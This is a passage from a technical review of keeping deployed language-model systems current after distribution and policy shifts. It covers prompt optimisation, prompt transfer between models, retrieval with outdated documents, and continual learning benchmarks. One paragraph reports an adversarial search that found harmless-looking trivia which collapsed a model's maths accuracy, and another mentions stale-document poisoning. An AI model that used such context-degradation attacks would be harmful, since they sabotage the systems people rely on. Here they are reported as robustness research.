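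*AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) provides better evidence on covariate shift. The study used GEPA to tune prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini, which had to keep a record of what a user wanted from services such as booking systems. The prompts were then frozen and tested on new dialogues, some involving services that had appeared in the search and some involving services that had not. Over 20 runs, doubling the search budget raised the share of fully correct records by an average of 3.5 points on familiar services and 3.2 on unfamiliar ones, so the benefit of the extra tuning carried over almost fully to new services. These figures compare more tuning with less, so they don't show the total gain over an untuned prompt.

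Individual edits are less reliable than the final prompts. On three other benchmarks, Chen and colleagues examined 458 rewrites that had passed the check on three examples. Only 233 improved the score on the full validation set, and 171 lowered it. A person who edits a prompt after reading three bad replies probably takes a similar risk, usually without a validation set to catch the failures.

Chen and colleagues' method replaces at most one of the three examples with an example chosen to expose a known weakness. In their first study, it beat ordinary GEPA on unfamiliar services with half the budget. In a larger replication, it was ahead at half the budget but slightly behind at the full budget, so its main benefit seems to be speed.

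Other optimisers have done worse outside their source tasks. *TextReg* (2026) tuned prompts on three tasks and tested them on related datasets with four models. Prompts from two existing optimisers, TextGrad and REVOLVE, often scored below a plain request to reason step by step. With Phi-3.5-Mini, REVOLVE's prompts scored below it on all six datasets. The paper's own optimiser, TextReg, penalises prompts that become too specific to their source tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, it beat TextGrad by about 10 points on harder versions of an object-tracking task. An operator should therefore always include the original, untuned prompt in any test on new inputs.

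### ACE: editing one entry at a time

Optimisers that rewrite the whole prompt can also lose what they have learned. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering*, and describe a case from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. The method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, had a model rewrite its accumulated notes after every task. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the system achieved without notes.

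Their own method, ACE, avoids it by never rewriting the whole text. The context is a playbook of short entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or did harm. One model attempts a task and marks which entries were useful or misleading. A second reviews the attempt and extracts lessons, and a third turns those lessons into a few new or corrected entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so no model can summarise away the rest of the playbook.

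All the methods in this comparison used DeepSeek-V3.1 and the correct answers from the training data:

| | Untuned | Demonstrations | GEPA | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 59.4 |
| Two financial benchmarks | 69.1 | 69.6 | 72.5 | 81.9 |

ACE also needed a quarter as many attempts as GEPA on AppWorld. The comparison includes no reinforcement learning, so ACE's lead over GEPA cannot be combined with GEPA's lead over GRPO to rank all three. Zhang and colleagues used each dataset's own training and test sets and did not set out to measure distribution shift. Their closest test is AppWorld's separate set of harder tasks, where the share of completed tasks rose from 41.5% to 57.3%. The gain was slightly larger than on the normal tasks, so the playbook at least remained useful on harder ones.

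An itemised playbook is attractive after a concept shift because someone can find the outdated entry and delete it. Zhang and colleagues mention this possible use but don't test it. It would work for an entry that states the 30-day window, but someone could easily miss an entry that advises offering a refund on any toaster under three weeks old, because that advice follows from the old rule without mentioning it.

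ACE can correct its own entries only if its feedback is reliable. On a financial labelling task, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE learned during the test without access to correct answers. If the company's reviewers were still applying the old refund policy, ACE would record that policy as a success. How well such a playbook works as an agent's long-term memory, or over several shifts in a row, is a separate question.

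Agrawal and colleagues count GEPA's short prompts as an advantage, while Zhang and colleagues defend ACE's long ones by arguing that models can pick out what is relevant. That ability has limits. When Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for harmless-looking additions that would damage performance, they found that a few lines of trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins, combined with a strict format rule, cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%. Ordinary playbook entries are unlikely to be that harmful, but entries about discontinued products may still do some harm.

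### The cost to ordinary questions

Tuning a prompt on the cases that go wrong after a shift may also affect the other cases. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, measured this effect using questions that contain a false assumption. One example asks where to find guide-dog breeders for children who are losing their sight to a particular cancer, when no such specialists exist. A good response corrects the assumption in such a question but simply answers an ordinary one.

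The researchers used GEPA to tune the system prompt of Gemini 3 Flash, either on false-premise questions alone or on questions with and without false premises. The table shows the share of answers about cancer that received the top grade when the model had no documents to consult. The last column is a weighted average that assumes 13% of questions have a false premise, the share the researchers found in 100 real questions from WildChat.

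| System prompt | False-premise questions | Ordinary questions | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 29% | 100% | 91% |
| Tuned on false-premise questions | 97% | 21% | 31% |
| Tuned on both | 50% | 96% | 90% |

The specialised prompt does very well on the questions it was tuned for but would do badly in realistic use. On these figures, it would beat the untuned prompt only if more than 54% of questions had false premises. The prompt tuned on both kinds of question would need a share above 16%. A sample of 100 is consistent with a true share of about 8% to 21%, so it is unclear whether that prompt or the untuned one is better. Wang and colleagues also note that patients may make more false assumptions than WildChat users do.

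The underlying problem was that Gemini could not check the premises well enough. Without outside evidence, it accepted only 33% of the true assumptions it was given from the ordinary cancer questions. The tuned prompt therefore made the model do much more of a kind of checking it did poorly. Giving the model web search raised the tuned prompt's share of top grades on ordinary questions from 21% to 62%, still far below the untuned prompt's share.

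The support company would run the same risk if it tuned its prompt only on the 18 late returns among its new tickets. It should include ordinary tickets in both the search and the test, and weight the scores by how common each kind of ticket is.

### Keeping the prompt, changing the model

Operators also replace the model while keeping a prompt they tuned for the old one. This isn't a distribution shift, because the tickets and the right answers stay the same. But the search selected instructions by how well they scored with the old model, so they may not be the best instructions for the new one.

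The most encouraging result comes from GEPA. Prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score across six benchmarks by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The transferred prompts also beat those that three other optimisers had tuned directly on GPT-4.1 Mini. However, half of the 9-point gain came from HotpotQA, where the starting prompt did little more than name the inputs and outputs. On LiveBench-Math, the transferred prompt gained only 1.1 points, compared with 5.9 for the one tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini.

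*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) found a similar pattern for questions about images. Prompts tuned on three older models and moved unchanged to Qwen3.5-4B beat a TextGrad prompt tuned on Qwen3.5-4B by 1.2 to 2.8 points, but a prompt tuned on Qwen3.5-4B with the same method as the transferred prompts beat TextGrad by 4.7. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, though generally by less, and a few did worse than the starting prompts.

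Other tests were less favourable:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged tuned prompts among 11 models on a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% relative to each model's untuned performance.
- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found gains in 31 of 49 transfers between models and losses in 16. This may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose each prompt for its score on the same puzzles that they used to test the transfer.
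- *APO-DD* (2026) tuned prompts for separating tangled conversations on Qwen3.5-9B, then moved them to Gemma-4-12B. Improved task instructions mostly kept their advantage. Prompts that had also changed how the chat was laid out mostly fell below the original.

A tuned prompt plausibly contains some material that explains the task and some that compensates for one model's tendencies. The explanation can help any model that lacked it, but the rest may not help a model with different tendencies. This would explain why transfer worked best where the starting prompt had the least detail, and worst on a familiar task such as comparing two sentences. It remains a guess, because none of these studies directly separates the two kinds of material.

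When the company changes models, it should compare at least three prompts on the same recent tickets: the original, the tuned one, and a version tuned again on the new model. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) proposes starting the new search from the old prompt and limiting it to similar prompts, so that it corrects the new model's errors without deleting instructions that still work. This is sensible after a change of model, but after a change of policy the company should first remove the old rule by hand, because the search may otherwise preserve it.

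Tuning again is cheap. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 on all six GEPA searches with GPT-4.1 Mini. Labels are scarcer, but each search used between 90 and 450 labelled examples, so the company could set aside 100 of its 300 new tickets for testing and still have enough for a search.

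## When facts or documents change, how well does retrieval keep a system current?

If the instructions state the refund window, someone has to find and edit it each time the policy changes. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the company can in principle replace one document without changing the instructions or the weights.

### One ticket through the system

Suppose a customer bought a toaster on 1 May, after the company had cut the refund window to 14 days, and writes on 21 May to return it. A typical system handles the ticket in five steps:

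1. Index. Before any ticket arrives, the system splits the company's documents into chunks of a few paragraphs. An embedding model computes an embedding for each chunk, which the system stores alongside the text.
2. Retrieve. The system embeds the ticket in the same way and finds, say, the 20 chunks with the most similar embeddings.
3. Rank. A slower model, called a cross-encoder, reads the ticket together with each of those chunks and keeps the best four.
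4. Place in the prompt. The system puts the four chunks in front of the ticket, along with the usual instructions.
5. Answer. The frozen model reads all this and drafts a reply, which should refuse the refund.

The search uses two models because each has a weakness, as Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*. An embedding model compresses each chunk before the question is known, which makes the search fast but loses detail. A cross-encoder keeps the detail but must reread every chunk for each new ticket, so it is only practical for a shortlist.

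Once the company replaces the old policy with the new one in the index, the system can apply the 14-day rule to the next ticket, without any labelled examples. But the update doesn't change other copies of the old rule, such as a help article that mentions 30 days in passing. Nor does it change the demonstrations in the prompt, the retriever or the model's own memory. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes RAG as shifting the reliability problem from the model to the retriever, because a model that receives the wrong passage will faithfully quote it.

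Errors in the two stages multiply. If the system finds the right passage for 80% of tickets, and the model uses it correctly in 90% of those cases, then retrieval supplies the right answer in

0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

or 72% of cases. In the other 28%, the model may still be right from memory or by luck, but after a concept shift its memory may well favour the old rule. Raising the first rate to 95% would bring the total to about 86%, while perfect use of the passages would bring it only to 80%. The company can measure the rates separately by checking whether the right passage came back for a sample of tickets, then handing the model the right passage and scoring its replies.

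Changing an index can also alter answers that were already correct. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) expanded an index from one segment of a web collection to seven and asked deepseek-v4-flash the same 400 factual questions with each version. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but answers from the two indexes disagreed 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% between repeated runs on the same index. The expansion therefore added about 10 points of disagreement. Replacing one policy page should change far fewer answers. But after reloading its whole document store, the company should compare both its average score and its individual replies to old test tickets with those from before the reload.

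### Retrieval against training on the new text

In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) write that earlier work, including a 2023 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, often found retrieval competitive with fine-tuning or better, mainly on questions that need a single fact. They tested questions that require combining several facts, using GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 to write more than 10,000 four-option questions about events of 2024, all later than the training data of the three models they tested. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 25.

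| Model | Unadapted | Trained on the articles | RAG | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Retrieval easily beat training on the articles, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on questions and answers beat both. The last column makes SFT look better at adding knowledge than it is. The training and test questions came from the same passages, so some probably covered the same facts. The SFT models also trained on a large set of practice questions, while the RAG prompt included only three examples. The same kind of training raised accuracy by 41 to 48 points on science questions, where the facts were not new, so much of the gain on the 2024 events probably came from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

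The result for training on the articles may be too low. Yang and colleagues describe splitting the articles into 1,000-token chunks that overlap by 200 tokens, and cutting off training sequences at 300 tokens. If both settings applied, the models trained on less than 40% of the text.

Better training data can narrow the gap between training on documents and retrieving them. In an experiment reported in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), training Llama 3 8B on synthetic text generated from a small collection of documents raised its accuracy on questions about them from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original model with retrieval scored about 60%, and the trained model did better still when it could also retrieve. The gain from synthetic text fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that adding rephrasings and spelled-out inferences to the training data fixes much of the weakness of fine-tuning on facts.

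A test on revised documents is closer to the refund case. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) compares retrieval with the best versions of one OLMo and two Llama models trained on the revisions. Retrieval matched or beat all of them, even when it had to search about 10,000 documents for the right one. Training can still work well if the data make the order of events clear. In *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), Gemma-2-9B-it trained on records that listed each person's recent history in chronological order, and its accuracy on current facts rose from 42% to 98%. But this requires a training run and a suitable set of records, and the support company has only one changed sentence.

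### How retrieval trades against pretraining

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied how to divide text between a model's training and its document store. They trained OLMo-2 models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, and gave them document stores of various sizes drawn from the same collection. They then fitted this formula to the error on each of nine benchmarks:

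L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × N^(−δ) × (D/N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the store, each rescaled to a convenient unit. P is the error without retrieval, and the rest of the formula is the improvement from retrieval. When δ and ζ are positive, as they were on seven benchmarks, this improvement shrinks as the model gets larger or trains on more text per parameter.

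The error here reflects the probability that a model gives to the right answer. When the measure was accuracy on multiple-choice questions, the pattern mostly reversed, and larger, better-trained models gained more from retrieval. Operators usually care about accuracy, so these results don't suggest that retrieval becomes less useful as models improve.

Fairly small stores gave most of the benefit. A store with one token per model parameter, or a billion tokens for a billion-parameter model, gave a median of 91% of the largest gain. These were general-knowledge questions, though, which many web pages might help answer. The refund rule may be on a single page, and if that page is missing, even a large store won't help with this ticket.

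Singh and colleagues also filled the store with text that the models had already trained on. For models with at least 728 million parameters, this preserved 72% to 92% of the gain from unseen text. So even if the company fine-tunes on its new policy, it should keep the policy in the index. The study is weaker evidence about concept shift, because the researchers did not design the store to contradict what the models had learned.

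### When the retriever misses the new document

An embedding model learns which texts belong together from the queries and documents available at training time. Shah and colleagues warn of a "silent degradation" as language and facts move away from that data. The system still returns four chunks for every ticket, and nothing in them shows that a better one exists. An embedding model whose training data didn't include the new thermostat's name might return a page about headphones for a ticket about pairing the thermostat.

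A new document may not use the words of the questions it answers, and this simpler problem is hard to separate from the effects of a retriever's age. In a software security example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), an engineer asks whether a known flaw in the lodash library is still unpatched. The notice that disclosed the flaw closely matches the question, but the note announcing the fix mentions a release and a version number. The note ranked 420th of 2,300 documents, so the system answered that the flaw was unpatched. The support company would have the same problem if it announced the refund change under the title "Updated terms of sale".

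Splitting documents into chunks adds another risk. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists fragmented evidence and incomplete coverage among the difficulties of RAG in private, fast-changing fields. If one chunk contains the 14-day limit and the next contains an exception for faulty goods, the system may retrieve only the limit.

Adding a short explanation to each chunk before embedding it, a technique Shah and colleagues describe, could help with both problems. For the new policy, the explanation might read "replaces the 30-day refund window; faulty goods are exempt". The company could also retrain the retriever, but it would need examples of tickets paired with the right passages and would have to embed all its documents again.

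To check for this problem, the company could mark the right passage for 50 recent tickets and 50 older ones, then count how often the system retrieves it in each set. With 50 tickets, a measured rate of 80% is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so the comparison would reveal only a large decline.

### When old and new versions both come back

A good retriever can make this failure more likely. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that if a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", a question is almost equally similar to both versions. Similarity measures what a passage is about, which is the same for both versions.

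In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often retrieval returns outdated documents. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and built a search engine over both the old and new versions of the articles. The top five results included a current document with the answer for 87% of questions, and an outdated one for 88%. When they made the search engine favour recent documents, the share of questions with an outdated document fell to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, to 70%.

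They then tested how well models answered questions when outdated passages were mixed with current ones. The prompt included the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the latest information. With one correct passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions perfectly. Adding one outdated passage reduced this to 81% and raised the share of wrong or misleading answers from 4% to 15%. For Llama 3.1 8B, perfect answers fell from 89% to 69%.

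The order of the passages also mattered, and the best order depended on the model. The table gives the share of perfect answers when the prompt contained one current and one outdated passage.

| Order | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By relevance | 83% | 68% | 56% |
| Newest first | 90% | 71% | 42% |
| Newest last | 75% | 64% | 70% |

These models date from 2024, but tests from late 2026 find related problems. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated documents can overturn answers a model would otherwise have got right, and that telling the model to follow the document makes this worse. *StaleBench* (2026) tested retrieval methods for an agent's memory, with two models writing the answers, and found that better ranking doesn't always help. In one case, the answers got worse with a method that nearly doubled retrieval accuracy.

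The best evidence for a remedy comes from German law. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote questions whose answers depend on which version of a statute applies. Their system extracts the date of the events from the question, discards every version not in force on that date, and then searches for relevant sections. The table shows the share of answers with a fully correct conclusion. Where two figures appear, they come from two ways of searching the remaining sections.

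| Which version applies | Model | From memory | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passed after training | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| One passed after training | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| An older one | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| An older one | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| An older one | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

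The memory scores are somewhat unfair, because the prompt told models to rely on the legal texts provided and to decline if they had too little information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of its 115 questions. ChatGPT-5.1 declined none but scored 40%, even though many questions had only two possible answers. It may have done worse than guessing because it confidently applied the old law.

The filter itself seems to matter, since Prior and colleagues report that accuracy on a subset of questions dropped substantially when they removed it, while the two search methods performed about equally. Ordinary web search did much better on events after October 2014 than on earlier ones, probably because it tends to return current law.

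Deleting the old policy is not always right, because a customer who bought a kettle the day before the refund change may still be entitled to 30 days. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) found the same problem in French tax law, where an index of current versions fails on questions that an earlier version governs. The company should store the start and end dates of each policy and filter by the date of purchase. Favouring recent documents would penalise every old page that is still correct, which may be why Ouyang and colleagues lost so many current results that way.

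A filter only works if the dates are right and the company has found every copy of the rule. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test built on simulated company documents such as chat messages, includes cases where one document supersedes another. It warns that a system that retrieves only the older document will report it as fact. A filter that allows undated documents would let in an undated chat message in which a supervisor explains the 30-day window.

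### When the model's memory disagrees

Even when the system retrieves only the current policy, that policy may conflict with what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of conflict from contradictions between passages. Early studies disagreed about whether models follow their memory or the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models in a 2021 study answered from memory about 47% of the time, whereas models in a 2024 study followed the document about 96% of the time. It attributes the gap mainly to differences in the documents. The 2021 study swapped one name for another in an existing passage, which made the passage less coherent, while the 2024 study used fluent text written to support the new answer.

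Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films and other creative works. In one version, a sentence before each question stated a wrong answer as fact. In a second version, the models answered first and then received the sentence. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document only | 99% | 98% | 96% |
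| After giving its own answer | 85% | 84% | 53% |
| After giving its own answer, best-known subjects | 72% | 71% | 43% |

So models' tendency to answer from memory instead of from the document is now a fairly small problem when the document comes first, at least for simple facts. The figures somewhat overstate how readily models override what they learned in training, because GPT-5.5 had learned the right answer to only 62% of the questions and Claude to 52%. But even on the best-known subjects, both followed a single document 99% of the time, which also makes an outdated document dangerous.

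Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the document every time. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the document only 6% to 8% of the time, while DeepSeek V3 followed it 71% of the time. So "Use only the documents" is a good instruction for the support assistant if a filter has already removed the old policy, but without that filter it could make the outdated documents more harmful.

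In longer chats, an assistant that tells a customer the refund window is 30 days and only then retrieves the policy may be less likely to correct itself. Retrieving the policy before the first reply avoids this. The model probably hasn't learned the specific refund rule well anyway, because few people have written about one appliance company's terms. It is more likely to have learned that shops generally allow 30 days, and these studies did not test general assumptions of that kind.

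### Proposed repairs

Some mistakes come to light only when an employee corrects a reply. Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, store each correction as a question, the right answer and the supporting passage. For a new query q, their system, PatchRAG, scores stored correction i as

score = λ × sim(q, question i) + (1 − λ) × sim(q, passage i)

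where sim is the similarity of two embeddings and λ is 0.5. The highest-scoring corrections go into the prompt as examples, and the weights don't change. Matching on the question helps when the passage uses different words. A correction about a toaster returned on day 20 could then reach a ticket about a late kettle, even if the policy page mentions neither.

With Llama-3 8B, the corrections raised the average score on three question-answering benchmarks from 52.6 to 62.3. RAFT, a fine-tuning method, improved from 52.5 to 57.3, but it had to be retrained before the corrections took effect. However, the corrections were paraphrases of the test questions with the right answers attached. The experiment shows that the system can recognise a reworded version of a question it has already seen, but it provides little evidence about whether a correction carries over to a different case under the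 same rule.

PatchRAG tolerated some bad feedback. When half of the stored answers were wrong, its average score was about 55, slightly above its score before any corrections. With three-quarters wrong, it fell to about 48. Storing both a right and a wrong answer to the same question also gave about 55. A later policy change would create this kind of conflict, so corrections need dates, as policies do.

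*Predict the Retrieval! Test Time Adaptation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TTARAG, a method that changes the model's weights for one query at a time. It splits each retrieved passage at a punctuation mark and trains the model to predict the second part from the query and the first part. After training on three such pairs, the model answers the query, and the system restores the original weights before the next query.

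On CRAG, a benchmark covering finance, sport, music, film and general questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 29.8% to 31.9%. Asking the model to reason step by step raised it to 31.6%. The gains on two medical datasets were much larger, from 55.6% to 75.0% on BioASQ and from 46.6% to 57.4% on PubMedQA. Some of that improvement may come from the format of the answers rather than medical understanding. ChatGLM-3-6B rose from 19.8% to 44.8% on PubMedQA, but its starting score was below the 33% expected from random guessing on the usual version of the test, which has three possible answers.

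TTARAG took about 2.5 seconds per query, compared with 0.4 for plain RAG and 4.3 for step-by-step reasoning. It could plausibly help with covariate shift, where the model handles the language of a new field badly. It would not help the model choose between two versions of a policy, because it trains on whatever the retriever returns, including the old version.

In Liu, Han and Huang (2026), *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, retrieval selects training data. Their method, KARITA, updates a text classifier as its inputs change over the years:

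1. It flags new documents on which the classifier is unsure, whose embeddings lie far from the old data, or that use terms rare in it.
2. For each flagged document, it retrieves the three most similar labelled documents from the past.
3. It rewrites these with synonyms, taken from a specialist thesaurus or suggested by GPT-4o-mini, to bring old and new terminology closer together.
4. It trains the classifier on the rewritten documents and their old labels.

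KARITA is therefore a form of retraining, although it needs no new labels. The table gives micro-F1 scores, out of 100, on later documents.

| Documents | Old classifier | With KARITA | Classifier trained on labelled later documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 52.9 | 64.0 | 76.7 |
| European Union laws | 64.5 | 73.7 | 86.1 |
| Computer science abstracts | 45.9 | 61.6 | 72.2 |

It closed 43% to 60% of the gap to the last column, a good result without new labels. But it depends on the old labels still being right, so it suits a change in terminology better than a change in policy. After the refund change, it would retrieve last year's approved late returns and train on their outdated labels.

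### Facts and skills

Almost all this evidence concerns facts. Retrieving a document seems to help less when the model has to do something new with it, such as build a legal argument. In the German law study, ChatGPT-5.1 with date-filtered statutes reached the right conclusion in 83% of cases about recent amendments, but its legal reasoning was fully correct in only 46% to 50%. When questions required several sections of the law, some in older versions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right conclusion in 74% to 79% of cases, and its reasoning was correct in 29% to 37%.

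To handle a new procedure, a system can retrieve worked examples instead of documents. *TDR* (2025) does this and cites earlier studies in which retrievers trained on feedback from a language model chose better examples than keyword search did. But examples don't reliably improve a RAG system. When Sun and colleagues added them to the retrieved passages, Llama-3.1-8B gained 7 points on PubMedQA but lost about 6 on BioASQ and 2 on CRAG. *Knowledge Augmented Finetuning Matters in both RAG and Agent Based Dialog Systems* (2025) argues for training a model to use retrieved knowledge rather than relying on prompts alone.

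A new format or style usually applies to every reply, so there is little reason to retrieve it for each ticket. If the company wants all its refusals to open with an apology and end with a link to the repair service, it can say so in the fixed instructions or include a few examples. In tests by Gröger and colleagues, four fixed demonstrations gave Qwen3.5-9B most of the gain on such traits that LoRA did. Retrieval is useful when the format depends on the ticket. If each country requires its own wording for a refused refund, for instance, the assistant needs to look up that wording as it would any other fact.

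## What happens when one shift follows another?

So far, each method has had to handle only one change. The support company will face several: a shorter refund window this month, a smart thermostat next month, and later a product not yet announced. Each adaptation starts from the result of the last one, so a new prompt or another round of training could undo earlier progress.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) tests eight methods on sequences of this kind, nearly all on Qwen3-8B. The eight do not include retrieval. GEPA and ACE rewrite the prompt. SFT, GRPO, SDFT and SDPO train the weights, and SDFT uses self-distillation from the previous stage's model. The other two compress context. Cartridges trains a short block of internal state to replace a long text, and In-place TTT adjusts some weights for each input, then resets them.

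The name SDPO is misleading here. The study expands it as sequential DPO, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. But the paper it cites for SDPO, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which the model teaches itself after reading feedback on its own attempt. The study's appendix describes a DPO-style objective, so these results are about preference training and are not evidence about the cited method, although the study groups them with self-distillation.

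### Scoring a sequence

After each stage, the researchers test the system on every stage, including those still to come. This fills a matrix in which R(i, j) is the score on stage j after adapting to stage i, and row 0 is the unadapted model. Suppose the support assistant adapts to thermostats, then air purifiers, then robot vacuums:

| | Thermostats | Purifiers | Vacuums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adapting | 50 | 20 | 30 |
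| After thermostats | 60 | 22 | 29 |
| After purifiers | 58 | 60 | 33 |
| After vacuums | 55 | 25 | 45 |

Backward transfer is the average change on earlier stages between the moment the system finished learning them and the end of the sequence. With K stages,

backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over stages 1 to K − 1

Thermostats fell by 5 points and purifiers by 35, so backward transfer is (−5 − 35) / 2 = −20. Forward transfer measures how much earlier stages helped before the system had trained on a new one:

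forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) over stages 2 to K

Purifiers had risen by 2 points and vacuums by 3, which gives +2.5.

These averages don't show how each score changed, since two falls of 20 points would also give −20. A system that never learns anything scores zero on both measures because it has nothing to forget. The final scores therefore matter as much as the transfer figures.

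### Three unrelated domains

The first sequence moves from calling software tools to questions about financial reports, then to multiple-choice biology. Each stage has 500 training examples. The prompt and weight-training methods use only the current stage's examples, while Cartridges and In-place TTT also train on those from earlier stages. GEPA gained almost 40 points on the finance questions, then lost nearly all of them while tuning on biology. ACE followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting score in all three domains.

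Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, reran the same sequence on Qwen3-8B and averaged three runs. Their description of SDPO matches the self-distillation method. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the methods and backward transfer calculated from their scores.

| Method | Tool use, after its stage | Tool use, at the end | Finance, after its stage | Finance, at the end | Biology, at the end | Backward transfer |
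|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 56.3 | 57.3 | 53.2 | 28.1 | 36.3 | −12.1 |
| ACE | 52.3 | 53.2 | 44.3 | 34.8 | 38.3 | −4.3 |
| SFT | 60.3 | 57.8 | 29.2 | 10.3 | 36.7 | −10.7 |
| SDFT | 63.8 | 62.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 | 43.3 | −1.2 |
| SDPO | 64.8 | 64.7 | 62.8 | 58.3 | 53.2 | −2.3 |
| GRPO | 68.1 | 51.2 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 49.9 | −8.5 |

GEPA's collapse on finance is clearly real, since it also happened with a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Luna, whose finance score fell from 68.3% to 46.2%. Retraining could also hurt performance. GRPO lost 17 points on tool use, and SFT ended up worse at finance than the untrained model. The two self-distillation methods kept most of what they had learned, so the choice of training method mattered at least as much as the choice between prompts and weights. Small gaps in the table mean little, because starting scores differed by up to four points between methods that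 began with the same model.

Part of what the methods learned and lost may have been the answer format. In the July study, each domain requires a different format, and an answer in the wrong one scores zero. Finance answers go in a box, and biology answers go between a pair of tags. A model prompted to use the biology format could therefore score zero on a finance question even if its arithmetic is right.

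### Monthly changes to Wikipedia

The second sequence covers facts that changed between four snapshots of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026. Each of the three stages has 500 changed facts for training. The test has 50 changed facts per stage and 50 facts that stayed the same throughout.

GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 18% in the first stage and 24% in the third. GRPO, which uses reinforcement learning, averaged only 1.6 points above the unadapted model and gained the most in the second stage, at 6.2 points. The study still rates reinforcement learning best at updating because the rating includes damage to unchanged facts. GEPA's score on unchanged facts fell from 32% to 26%, and SDFT's fell from about 30% to 15%. GRPO was the only weight-training method whose scores on changed and unchanged facts did not move in opposite directions.

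Counting unchanged facts is reasonable because most questions are about things that have not changed. A gain of 10 points on changed facts would outweigh a loss of 6 points on the rest only if more than 37.5% of questions concerned changed facts. But the test is too small to support the ranking. With 50 facts, GEPA's 6-point loss amounts to three questions, and GRPO's average gain is less than one question per stage. The researchers averaged eight answers to each question, which reduces random variation in the model's answers but does not enlarge the sample of facts.

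The set-up may also have prevented most methods from learning the answers. If the 50 test facts were not among the 500 training facts, a model could not have learned them in training, because knowing one town's new mayor does not help it name another's. GEPA may have had an advantage because its search was rewarded for success on a validation set of changed facts. The study lists only one such set per stage, so the search may have used the same facts as the final test.

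Because many Wikipedia edits only reformat or reorder something, the researchers also built a cleaner version. They kept only the kinds of fact that can really change, used a language model to filter out cosmetic edits, and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. The apparent trade-off then largely disappeared. SDFT no longer harmed unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. GRPO and the preference-training method both reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the unadapted model. These results still favour training on scored attempts, but they remove most of the evidence that self-distillation corrupts old knowledge.

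Retrieval, the obvious method for this task, would make it unnecessary to memorise the facts. The comparison therefore shows which ways of memorising changed facts do the least harm, but not that a company needs its model to memorise them.

### Six years of company filings

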